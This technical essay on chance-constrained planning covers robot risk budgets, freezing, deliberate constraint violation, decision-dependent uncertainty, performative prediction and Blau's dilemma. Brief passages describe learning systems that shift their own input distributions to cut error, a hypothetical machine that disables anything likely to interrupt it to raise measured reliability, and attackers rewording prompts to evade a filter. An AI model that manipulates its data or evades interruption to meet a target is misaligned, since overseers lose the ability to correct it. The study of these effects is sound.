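Equal shares are simple but often inefficient. In 2008, Ono and Williams proposed risk allocation, in which the planner chooses the shares together with the actions. Ono and colleagues illustrate it with a racing driver whose chance of hitting a wall must stay below 0.1%. A good driver passes close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the route, and keeps well away from it on the straights, where doing so adds almost no time.

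Suppose the track has ten stretches, one of them a corner, and the car's position error is normal with a standard deviation of 20 cm. If each stretch gets an equal 0.01% share of the risk, the driver needs a margin of 74 cm everywhere. Giving 0.091% to the corner and 0.001% to each of the other stretches keeps the total at 0.1%, but reduces the margin at the corner to 62 cm and raises it elsewhere to 85 cm.

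With normal errors, the way the risk budget is divided matters less as the target gets stricter. Giving the corner almost the whole budget would shrink its margin by at most 17% when the total risk limit is 0.1%, and by at most 6% when the limit is one in a billion. Under a power law with γ = 3, the margin could shrink by about 54% at either limit.

The planner built by Ono and colleagues also accepts separate risk budgets for different kinds of failure. In their example, a passenger in a small automated aircraft wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, through a scenic area. The passenger accepts a 1% chance of missing part of the itinerary, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner can also reserve some risk for gusts that require a stronger correction than the aircraft can make.

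The controller in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) revises the risk allocation during the trip, whereas fixed shares give a distant obstacle as much of the budget as a close one. Like other model predictive controllers, it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the system's new state. Each time it plans, it chooses new shares and one of 125 ready-made rules for how strongly to correct disturbances.

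In one simulation, a vehicle had to reach a target area without entering a forbidden region. The total permitted risk was 0.15 over ten steps, and the objective also included a penalty on risk. Raising this penalty tenfold produced longer routes that kept further from the forbidden region. The fastest version of the method averaged 0.35 seconds per decision, compared with 224 seconds for solving a separate problem for each correction rule.

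The limit of 0.15 applies to each ten-step plan, and the controller starts a new plan with a fresh budget at every step. The total risk of a long trip can therefore be much higher than 0.15. If each step used a tenth of the budget and the steps were independent, a 100-step trip would have a 78% chance of at least one violation. Barbosa and Löfberg also do not guarantee that a controller with an acceptable plan now will have one at the next step.

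### When no plan meets the limit

If no plan meets the risk limit, the controller needs a fallback, usually braking. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this brings a robot to a standstill.

Mustafa and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot following a path among six pedestrians. The robot's target speed was 2 metres per second, while the pedestrians walked at about 1 metre per second with random variations. The controller made a new plan 20 times a second, each covering the next four seconds in 20 steps. It used the scenario approach to keep the collision probability at each step below a limit of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and braked as hard as possible if it found no acceptable plan. They counted a run as "temporary freezing" if the robot took more than two seconds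 to start moving again after a stop.

The table shows their results over 100 simulations. A task was incomplete if the robot left its path to avoid someone and did not get back to it in time.

| Collision limit per step | Temporary freezing | Average speed (m/s) | Highest collision probability of a plan | Incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 1.15 | 0.0094 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 1.18 | 0.0456 | 9% |
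| 0.2 | 8% | 1.24 | 0.0727 | 4% |
| All three planners combined | 5% | 1.23 | 0.0454 | 6% |

Tightening the limit on collision probability from 0.2 to 0.05 doubled the rate of freezing and reduced average speed by 7%. But the strictest controller used less than a fifth of its allowed risk, which means much of its caution came from the solution method rather than the limit. The combined controller corrects for this by running all three planners at once and calculating the collision probability of each plan. It then follows the least cautious plan whose probability is below 0.05. This kept the risk within the strictest limit and reduced freezing from 16% to 5%.

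With ten pedestrians, the strictest controller froze in 21% of runs and hit nobody, while the loosest froze in 8% and had collisions in 3%. The combined controller froze in 10% and also hit nobody. When the pedestrians could also change direction suddenly, the strictest controller had collisions in 1% of runs, the loosest in 8% and the combined one in 2%.

These collision rates are far lower than the limits alone would guarantee. A robot with an independent 5% chance of a collision at each of the 90 steps in an 18-second trip would crash on 99% of such trips. The real rates are probably lower because the limit applies to predictions up to four seconds ahead, and the robot can usually react before a predicted collision happens.

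Even the strictest of these limits is loose compared with a target of many nines. In the simpler pedestrian model, a person's predicted position four seconds ahead has a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres in each direction. To stay clear on either side with 95% probability, the robot has to treat a strip about 2.7 metres wide as blocked. At 99.999%, the strip widens to about 5.1 metres, and a few pedestrians would block a wide hall.

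### Halting because of a loose estimate

A robot that overestimates the risk may also stop in front of a gap it could safely pass through. In *Safe Motion Planning with Environment Uncertainty*, Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023) derived an exact formula for the collision probability of round objects with normally distributed position errors. They compared it with several published approximations in a simulation where the robot had nine possible actions and a 1% limit on collision probability.

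With three of the approximations, every action near an obstacle appeared to carry a risk above 1%, and the robot stopped. With the exact formula, it passed the obstacle and reached its goal in seven rounds of planning. When Thomas and colleagues allowed more actions, the robot also got round the obstacle with the three approximations, but by a longer route, and with one of them it needed 15 rounds.

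Approximations can also underestimate the risk of collision. In another comparison, a very small robot was touching a very small obstacle, and the true collision probability was about 15%. Two of the same three approximations gave 0.46% and 0.61%, and the third gave 50%. A robot using either of the first two would have accepted the position under a 1% limit.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem in crowds. In a sufficiently complex environment, a planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*). One cause is that the areas where people might be grow as the planner plans further ahead, until together they block every route. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*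 (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

Better predictions of each person's path would not always solve the problem. A dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for a robot that expects nobody to make room for it. With perfect predictions, such a robot would be certain of a collision on every route, so even a very loose α would not get it moving. People step aside for one another, and Trautman and colleagues argue that a robot can avoid freezing by anticipating this cooperation. Trautman's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, concludes that a model of cooperation is critical for safety and efficiency.

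Stopping, like an investor's retreat into a safe asset, works only if doing nothing counts as success. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Even a slow indoor robot can block a corridor. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) identifies areas where a robot might freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around them. In challenging scenarios, it reduced freezing by more than 80%.

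A fallback needs its own safety check, but the controller of Mustafa and colleagues brakes without checking whether braking meets the collision limit. If no available action meets the limit, the chance constraint rules them all out without ranking them. The designer could instead program the controller to choose the action least likely to cause a collision, which would make the controller a probability maximizer in the most dangerous situations.

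### Deliberate violation

A controller with one risk budget for the whole trajectory has no incentive to avoid further violations after the first, because the trajectory already counts as unsafe. Schmid and colleagues showed that the best policy for a joint chance constraint can therefore abandon safety after a first violation, and can even commit that violation deliberately. A controller that plans a few seconds at a time still has an incentive to avoid violations after a collision, because it applies its limit again at every step.

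They solve the problem by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. This requires a description of the present that includes everything relevant to later decisions. The robot's position isn't enough, because the controller must also know whether the trajectory has already been unsafe. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a yes-or-no variable, b, which equals 1 while the trajectory has been safe and changes permanently to 0 at the first violation. The method has four steps:

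1. Offer a reward, λ, for reaching the end with b still equal to 1.
2. Work backwards to find the policy with the lowest expected cost after subtracting the expected reward.
3. Raise λ if this policy is not safe enough, lower it if the policy is safer than necessary, and repeat.
4. If no single policy meets the target exactly, choose at random between a safer policy and a cheaper one before each run.

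Schmid and colleagues proved that the best mixture needs only two policies. If the safer one succeeds with probability V₁ and the lower-cost one with probability V₀, the controller uses the safer one with probability (1 − α − V₀)/(V₁ − V₀). With V₁ = 99.9%, V₀ = 90% and a target of 1 − α = 99%, it uses the safer policy in about 91% of runs. In the other 9%, by design, it uses the lower-cost policy, which fails 10% of the time.

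Once b is 0, the controller can no longer earn the reward, so it only minimizes cost. While b is 1, it compares the reward with the cost of staying safe. If every safe action has a high enough cost, the controller chooses an action that is likely, or even certain, to violate the constraint.

### A three-step example

Suppose a delivery robot must pass three fenced yards. At each one, it can take a 10-minute detour or cut through the yard in 2 minutes. Entering even one yard violates the constraint, and α is 10%.

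| Policy | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detour three times | 30 minutes | Safe |
| Enter the first yard, then detour twice | 22 minutes | Violation |
| Enter all three yards | 6 minutes | Violation |

If the robot enters the first yard, it loses the reward λ. Entering the other two yards then carries no further penalty and saves 16 more minutes, so the second policy is never the best choice. The robot saves 24 minutes in total if it first violates the constraint at the first yard, 16 if at the second and 8 if at the third. A robot that is going to violate the constraint should therefore do so at the start.

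When λ is exactly 24 minutes, three detours and three shortcuts are equally good. The best policy enters all three yards on 10% of trips and none on the rest, and averages 27.6 minutes. Under Boole's inequality, the three entries would count as three separate failures, so such trips would be allowed only one time in 30.

A stricter target makes these trips rarer but doesn't improve the robot's behavior on them. At 99.999% reliability, the robot takes the shortcuts on one trip in 100,000, and on that trip it still enters all three yards.

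Violations can be planned. Suppose that floods on 1% of days make each detour take 100 minutes, that the robot knows before it leaves whether the day is flooded, and that α is 1%. The best policy is then to detour on every ordinary day and enter the yards on every flooded one. An investor with a VaR limit does much the same by leaving losses uninsured in the market states where insurance is most expensive.

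### Tests on a vehicle and a fishery

Schmid and colleagues compared their method, which penalizes only the first unsafe step, with an earlier one based on Boole's inequality, which penalizes every unsafe step. In one test, a simulated vehicle had 20 steps to get close to a target point and stay there, and had to avoid a restricted area with 90% probability. Both policies met the safety target, but the average cost was 7,260 with the new method and 7,580 with the old one. Under the old policy, a vehicle that entered the restricted area left it as fast as possible, while under the new one it drove on through, because leaving would no longer have made the trajectory count as safe.

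In the other test, a manager had to catch as much fish as possible over 100 periods, with a 75% probability of keeping the stock above 13 units throughout. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers. At the same level of safety, the catch was 130.13 units with the new method and 121.69 with the old one. Under the new policy, the manager fished more heavily early on and, if a collapse became likely, tried to catch whatever was left. Under the old policy, the manager protected the stock until near the end and then deliberately destroyed it.

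The fishery is also an unfavourable case for Boole's inequality. A stock that collapses early stays below 13 units in every later period, so one collapse counts as many failures. Schmid and colleagues report that the original version of the earlier method, which also uses the inequality to check the target, would have found no acceptable policy. To compare the methods, they had to measure the true probability instead.

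### Possible remedies

Adding a penalty λ for every unsafe step favours policies that return to safety, but it can also favour a policy that is more likely to become unsafe. Schmid and colleagues give an example with three steps and two policies that have the same objective value before the penalty. The first has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the start and staying unsafe for all three steps. The second has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe, but only at the last step. The expected penalty is 0.3λ for the first and 0.2λ for the second, so the second is selected however large λ is. This is a mistake if a single unsafe step is as bad as three, but it may be reasonable if the harm grows with the time spent in danger.

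Schmid and colleagues don't propose a remedy of their own, but they say their formulation suits tasks that repeatedly restart from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters after the first violation. An uncrewed spacecraft that is destroyed on impact meets the second condition because nothing is left to protect, but a robot in a crowd doesn't, because after hitting one person it still has to avoid the others.

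One alternative is to apply the limit again at every step, as predictive controllers do. The robot then stays careful after a failure, but its total risk grows with the length of the trip, and it may freeze. Another alternative is to include the harm from each violation in the objective. In the delivery example, if each entry into a yard counts as more than 8 minutes of harm, the detour is always the better choice on ordinary days, even if α would permit some violations. On flooded days, the harm would have to exceed 98 minutes for the detour to be better, so the designer has to estimate how bad a violation is.

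## Changing the source of the uncertainty

The delivery robot enters the yards on flooded days because its model takes the floods as given. Its owner could also pay for a drain. When a decision can affect the distribution of ξ in this way, the problem becomes

minimize c(x) subject to P_x( g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

The subscript in P_x shows that the probabilities depend on the decision x, which now appears twice in the constraint. A larger stock is sufficient for more values of ξ, while a drain or a contract makes the problematic values less likely.

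### Three ways to change the distribution

A planner can make the uncertain quantity less variable. Regular maintenance makes breakdowns rarer, and contracts can even out customers' orders. Better forecasts also reduce the variance in the model, although they change the planner's information rather than demand itself. In *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026), for example, a costly learning decision sets the variance of each demand.

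A planner can also influence the people or systems that create the uncertainty. The warehouse has room for 140 units but needs 142.6 to reach five nines. If the planner raises the price until average demand falls by 2.7 units, and the standard deviation stays at 10, then 140 units are enough. Customers who can no longer afford the product don't count as failures, because the constraint covers only unfilled orders. Similarly, a machine that disabled anything likely to interrupt it would raise its measured reliability.

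The remaining option is to change where operations take place so that outcomes vary less. A wind-power company, for example, can build at sites with steadier wind or spread its turbines across several sites. Dividing the same number of turbines evenly among four independent, equally variable sites, instead of putting them all at one, halves the standard deviation of total output.

### A buffer or an intervention

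The following example is purely illustrative. A warehouse faces normally distributed demand with a standard deviation of 10, and each unit of buffer (stock above average demand) costs 1. The firm can also pay 20 for a one-off intervention, such as contracts that even out orders, which halves the standard deviation to 5. If z is the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(1 − α), the two plans cost

buffer only: 10z; intervention and a smaller buffer: 20 + 5z

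The intervention saves 5z units of buffer, so it pays once z exceeds 4.

| Reliability | z | Buffer only | Intervention and buffer | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33 | 23.3 | 31.6 | Buffer |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 30.9 | 35.5 | Buffer |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 37.2 | 38.6 | Buffer |
| 99.999% | 4.26 | 42.6 | 41.3 | Intervention |
| 99.9999% | 4.75 | 47.5 | 43.8 | Intervention |

The optimizer switches plans at a target failure rate of about 1 in 31,600. Both plans have a total cost of 40 at that point, but after the switch the buffer drops from 40 units to 20 and the firm starts changing its customers' behaviour. A very small change in the target can therefore alter the plan substantially.

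The saving from this change may be small. At five nines, intervening lowers the cost by only 1.3, or 3%. If the contracts harm customers in a way the cost function omits, and that harm exceeds 1.3, the optimizer makes the wrong choice.

### When a stricter target must lead to intervention

Let F be the fixed cost of an intervention, and let q₀(α) and q₁(α) be the buffers required without it and with it. At a price of 1 per unit, the intervention pays when

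q₀(α) − q₁(α) > F

If demand has no upper limit and the intervention shrinks every deviation from the average by the same proportion, the left side grows without limit as α approaches zero. The intervention is therefore worthwhile at a strict enough reliability target, whatever its fixed cost.

That target may be far higher than any that people use. If halving the standard deviation cost 200 instead of 20, it would be worthwhile only if z exceeded 40, which for a normal distribution means a failure rate below about 10⁻³⁴⁹. Heavy tails make the target much lower. If demand follows Student's t distribution with γ = 3 and the same standard deviation, halving the standard deviation is worthwhile from about 99.7% reliability if it costs 20, and from somewhere between five and six nines if it costs 200. At nine nines, the firm should pay at most 30 to halve the standard deviation under the normal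 distribution, but almost 3,000 under Student's t.

The switch may never happen if demand is bounded. With uniformly distributed demand and a standard deviation of 10, demand never exceeds its average by more than 17.3 units. Halving the spread saves at most 8.7 units of buffer, so an intervention costing 20 always costs more than it saves, even at α = 0.

An intervention may also act on the wrong part of the distribution. Suppose demand is the sum of a normal quantity and an independent power-law quantity. At very strict targets, the power-law part determines almost the whole buffer, so an intervention that reduces the variability of only the normal part barely reduces the buffer.

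Interventions can also bring their own risks. Suppose the contracts in the example carry a one-in-a-million chance per period of a legal dispute that stops all deliveries. At five nines, the firm can offset this risk by holding slightly more stock, and intervening still costs less than relying on the buffer (41.4 against 42.6). At six nines, the disputes alone account for the entire permitted failure rate, so the optimizer returns to the buffer.

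### Decision-dependent uncertainty in operations research

According to *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019), operations researchers have studied decisions that affect when information arrives more often than decisions that affect the probabilities. In an example from *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025), a company learns about a gas reservoir only after installing drilling equipment, so its decision to drill affects when the uncertainty is resolved but not what is underground.

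Letting decisions change the uncertainty makes problems harder to solve. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) studies linear problems in which a plan must work for every value of ξ in a given set. These are easy to solve when the set is a fixed polyhedron, but become NP-complete if the decision can shift the set's boundaries, even linearly. Solution methods have since improved. *Solution of Stochastic Facility Location Problems with Combinatorially many Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2025) reports solving, within minutes, problems with up to 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) possible distributions.

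*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) examines whether the extra effort is worthwhile by comparing a set of demand distributions that changes with the decision against one that stays fixed. Its two examples are a seller whose prices affect the mean and variance of demand, and a company whose choice of locations does the same. In both, the planner minimizes the expected cost under the worst distribution in the set.

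Modelling the dependence reduced costs on fresh data by up to 11% on average for the seller and 7% for the company choosing locations. It also narrowed the gap between the seller's predicted and actual costs by up to 65% on average. The larger problems took between 2 and 25 times as long to solve.

*Joint Planning and Operations of Wind Power under Decision-dependent Uncertainty* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses how many turbines to build at each site under chance constraints that keep the probability of overloading any power line below 10%. The constraints are distributionally robust, meaning they must hold for every distribution in a stated set, and here that set depends on where the turbines are built.

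With 400 turbines in total, making nine sites available instead of five reduced the cost of managing fluctuations by 23%. With nine sites, this cost was also 6% lower than under a robust model that ignored differences in variability between sites. Total cost typically changed by less than 1%, because construction and generation account for most of it. Using estimated correlations between sites sometimes made output less steady than using the variances alone, so poor data about the distribution can mislead a planner who tries to improve it.

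### Predictions that change outcomes

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized this by letting each model x produce its own data distribution, P_x. It defined a performatively optimal model as one with the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces. A performatively stable model is one that no other model beats on the data the stable model produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

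Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. For one type of coin, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + x, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εx, where ε measures the influence of the prediction. A second type of coin is the mirror image. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the results are:

| Model | x | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
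| Trained on data from before deployment | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Performatively stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's prediction is too extreme by almost 7 percentage points, but it pushes the coin further from 50:50 and so makes the flips easier to predict. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), calls this "steering", as opposed to "learning", which means fitting the data as they are.

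Retraining involves only learning. In the coin example, it moves x from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and so on toward the stable value of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and small changes in the model have small enough effects on the data.

This distinction determines whether a strict target leads to intervention. Suppose the warehouse planner re-estimates demand every year and orders the cheapest adequate stock, treating the latest distribution as fixed. In this planner's model, the intervention costs 20 and doesn't reduce the required buffer, so the planner never chooses it, even at nine nines. An optimizer switches to intervention at five nines only if it models its own effect on the distribution or discovers that effect by trial and error.

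*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that stable models can be arbitrarily worse than optimal ones. However, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests that an AI model that only seeks a stable prediction could be safer, because it does not choose among stable predictions to serve a goal.

### Guarantees when the data respond

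Later researchers have tried to guarantee reliability when deployment changes the data. In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) applied the idea of stability to chance constraints. Their solution is a plan that, under the distribution it creates, has the lowest objective value of all plans that meet the target. They proved that repeatedly drawing samples and solving the scenario problem converges to this plan if the decision affects the distribution weakly enough.

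Zhu and Han illustrated the method with a filter that blocks malicious prompts to a language model while attackers reword their prompts to get past it. In their equations, however, the rewording makes malicious prompts easier for the filter to recognize. The example therefore shows that the method converges, but not that the filter can resist evasion.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, considered a lender that approves some applications automatically. The lender starts by approving none and relaxes its threshold step by step, choosing the loosest threshold for which

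measured loss + allowance for sampling error + guard × size of the step ≤ limit

The guard allows for applicants changing their behaviour in response to the new threshold. It must be at least as large as the sensitivity of losses to the threshold. In a simulation where applicants could improve their apparent risk score, losses stayed within the limit for guards that met this requirement and for some smaller ones.

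A limit on CVaR needs a larger guard, because a small shift in the whole distribution can greatly shift its tail. For the worst 10% of cases, the guard must be ten times the sensitivity. For the worst 0.001%, the same formula gives a guard of 100,000 times the sensitivity, which would force the lender to take extremely small steps.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors that influence the data they are applied to. Each predictor outputs a set of possible answers, which must include the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The ratio L measures how much the data distribution changes for a given change in the predictor. When L is 1 or more, no method using a finite amount of data can guarantee this probability in every such environment without sometimes listing every possible answer. When L is below 1, the amount of data needed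 for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as large at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as large at L = 0.9.

### Learning systems that shift their own inputs

A learning system can also start to influence what it predicts without anyone having designed it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a system that predicts two random numbers, both zero on average. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the mean squared error on the first number and removes all of the second number's variance, so total error falls if that variance exceeds 0.25. As in the warehouse, taking on a fixed loss reduces variability.

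Systems with ordinary training almost never exploited this, because each update reduced only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to make the high prediction had lower errors later, so the procedure copied them. With large populations, the systems often learned to shift the distribution, although the task and the error measure had not changed.

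As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited a different learner. This worked well in the simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendation.

### Evidence on stricter targets

None of these studies held the problem fixed, tightened the reliability target, and measured how much further the optimizer shifted the distribution. Chen and colleagues kept the permitted violation probability at 10% in the wind-power tests. Li and colleagues varied the guard but fixed the loss limit in their main experiments. The claim that stricter targets favour intervention therefore rests on calculations like the warehouse example.

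The closest experiment is the news simulation, in which Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at different levels of accuracy. Recommenders with population-based training changed the audience less than ordinary ones below about 60% accuracy, but above that level they changed both users' interests and the mix of users more. This fits the idea that only strong optimizers find and exploit their influence on the data. However, the researchers did not set the accuracy levels as targets, since these resulted from training, and they designed the simulated users to change their interests in response to recommendations.

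## When a decision-maker prefers to know less

Under a chance constraint, a better forecast can make a reliability target more expensive to meet, even though it narrows the range of demand a warehouse must prepare for. Suppose demand is 10 units with probability 90% and 100 units with probability 10%, and the planner may run short with probability up to 10%. Without a forecast, a stock of 10 is enough. If the planner learns the demand before ordering and the 10% limit applies given that information, the planner must stock 100 units whenever demand will be 100, and the average stock rises to 19.

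### Blau's dilemma

The increase occurs because a perfect forecast removes the uncertainty that the 10% allowance was for. Once the planner knows that demand will be 100, any smaller stock fails with certainty, so the planner has to order all 100 units. The result is different if the limit applies only to the overall share of periods with a shortage:

| Planner's knowledge | Where the 10% limit applies | Stock when demand is 10 | Stock when demand is 100 | Average stock | Shortages |
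|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Overall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Perfect forecast | After every forecast | 10 | 100 | 19 | 0% |
| Perfect forecast | Overall | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10% |

The value of the forecast is the stock it saves, which is −9 units if the limit applies after every forecast and +1 if it applies overall. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example where partial information has a negative value and perfect information has an even lower one. The warehouse example can produce the same ordering. If a forecast correctly predicts half the high-demand periods and gives no false alarms, demand will be 100 in about 5% of the periods without a warning. The planner can ignore that risk, and the average stock is 14.5 units.

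A nearly useless forecast can be worse than a perfect one. Suppose a forecast only divides periods into two equal groups, with a 9% chance of high demand in one and an 11% chance in the other. The planner must stock 100 units in every period of the second group, which raises the average stock to 55.

### What each reading implies

With a perfect forecast and a limit that applies after every forecast, the extra stock eliminates shortages, but it takes 90 extra units to prevent each one. This is a pure loss in the model because the objective includes only the amount of stock, with no benefit for exceeding the reliability target. Information can also make the target impossible to meet. A warehouse with room for only 50 units can satisfy the constraint as long as nobody knows when demand will be high, but no plan is acceptable once a forecast reveals it.

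An overall limit avoids both problems because the planner can always ignore the forecast and order 10 units as before. But under this limit, the planner orders nothing in the periods when customers want the most, like the fuel supplier that fails in every freezing week, because 10 units would not prevent a shortage anyway.

Climate targets raise the same difficulty. Suppose a government wants a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C, and research then shows that the climate is too sensitive for any policy to achieve this. If the target applies to the updated probability, no policy satisfies it. If it applies to the probability averaged over everything the research might have found, the government may stop cutting emissions altogether, because its success under other findings would be enough to meet the target.

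### The debate

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, complained that Blau had moved from one basic model to philosophical objections that he only sketched. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) made a broader criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, which compared chance constraints with models in which the planner pays to correct a shortage after it happens. They argued that the two kinds of model can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent. For example, the warehouse's 99% target and the matching emergency price stop being equivalent once a price changes. They found little evidence that users of chance constraints took the necessary care, and called the technique "seriously deficient" for modelling.

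In *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983), Charnes and Cooper argued that their critics had condemned the whole method from one simple, artificial example and had analysed that example incorrectly.

Other researchers tried to reconcile chance constraints with ordinary decision theory. In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) studied a planner who can draw a sample to learn about an unknown feature of the distribution. When he added a utility function to the problem, the planner no longer preferred to know less. In *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, LaValle (1987) objected that this utility function created a different problem, so the result did not refute Blau. Jagannathan's *Response* offered a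 counterexample to part of LaValle's argument. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau (1987) used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show that the value of information remains hard to explain within chance-constrained programming.

The best defence of chance constraints is that requiring the limit to hold after every forecast is stricter than requiring it to hold overall, so Blau's comparison is between the costs of two different standards. This is true of the warehouse, where reliability rises from 90% to 100%. But a planner instructed only to meet "90%" still doesn't know which standard to use, and both have awkward consequences.

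### The principle that chance constraints violate

Expected-utility theory includes an axiom called independence. If someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, they should also prefer a gamble between A and a third lottery C to a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities.

A chance constraint can reverse a planner's preference between two options when each is mixed with the same third option. When demand is certain to be 100, the planner prefers stocking 100 units (A) to stocking 10 (B), because B always fails. Suppose this situation arises only 10% of the time, and the rest of the time is an ordinary period with a stock of 10 (C). The mixture of B and C fails 10% of the time, which the constraint allows, and it costs less than the mixture of A and C, so the planner prefers it.

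Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved that anyone who violates independence will turn down free information in some situation. In the warehouse example, the planner knows that a warning will force an order of 100 units, so accepting the forecast amounts to choosing the mixture with A. Declining it amounts to choosing the mixture with B.

The argument assumes that the planner can't commit in advance to ignoring a warning. A planner who could make that commitment would have no reason to refuse the forecast, and an overall limit in effect permits it. Wakker also assumes that receiving the information costs nothing and doesn't change what the person wants. He accepts that critics may find the reasoning circular, and suggests they could read it as a proposal about what decision theory should require. Critics of independence, such as the economist Maurice Allais,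 hold that choosing before a chance event differs from choosing after it.

### Replacing the limit with a penalty

A penalty for each shortage removes the negative value of information. Suppose each shortage costs as much as 500 units of stock. Without a forecast, the best plan is to stock 10 units, for an average total cost of 60. A perfect forecast lowers the average cost to 19. More generally, free information never raises the expected cost for a planner who minimizes it, because the planner can always ignore a forecast and do as well as before.

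A fixed penalty for a shortage doesn't always stop the planner from abandoning customers. If the penalty equals the price of 50 units, a planner who knows that demand will be 100 orders nothing, because paying the penalty is cheaper than buying 100 units. A charge for each missing unit solves this problem if it is higher than the price of a unit, because ordering all 100 is then the cheapest option.

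### Blau's dilemma at stricter targets

For most demand distributions, a stricter α makes a perfect forecast more valuable. In the example, if α falls just below 10%, the uninformed planner needs 100 units and the forecast saves 81. With normal demand, the forecast would save the original warehouse an average of 23.3 units at 99% reliability and 42.6 at 99.999%. A perfect forecast raises the average stock only when average demand exceeds the VaR. For the Pareto demand with γ = 3, this requires an α above about 30%.

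The dilemma persists when a large event is just rare enough to ignore. Let demand be 100 with probability exactly α, and 10 otherwise. If the limit applies after every forecast, a perfect forecast raises the average stock by 90α, which is 9 units at α = 10% but only 0.0009 at five nines. A weak forecast that puts the chance of high demand at 0.9α in half of the periods and 1.1α in the others raises the average stock from 10 to 55, whatever α is. At five nines, the planner must stock ten times as much after a warning that moves the probability from 10 in a million to 11 in a million.

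### Satellite collision warnings

Satellite operators face a similar problem when another object is due to pass close by. They often base the decision to manoeuvre on whether the computed probability of a collision exceeds a threshold. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines why poorer tracking data can lower that probability, an effect called probability dilution.

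Let D be the predicted miss distance, R the combined radius of the two objects, and S the standard deviation of the tracking error in each direction across the approach. If errors are normal and S is much larger than R,

computed collision probability ≈ (R² / 2S²) × exp(−D² / 2S²)

As S grows, the exponential term rises because a collision becomes more compatible with the data. The first term falls because the same total probability is spread over a larger area, while the objects stay the same size. Eventually the fall outweighs the rise. For a predicted miss of 25 metres and a combined radius of 5 metres, the exact calculation gives:

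| Tracking error (S) | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.21% |
| 17.5 m | 1.5% |
| 100 m | 0.12% |
| 800 m | 0.002% |

Balch and colleagues say that tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres, so dilution is common. When S is ten times R, even a predicted direct hit has a collision probability of only 0.5%.

The mathematics would be appropriate if the trajectories were random. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are certain to collide until one fires a faulty thruster in a random direction. A stronger random push would make a collision less likely. Recomputing the same course from worse data would not, because it doesn't change either satellite's path.

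Better data can therefore first raise the computed collision probability above the threshold and then bring it back down. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) cites the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example of dilution. An operator who wanted only to save fuel while staying below the threshold might prefer not to buy better tracking data, like the planner who declines a forecast.

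### Missed collisions

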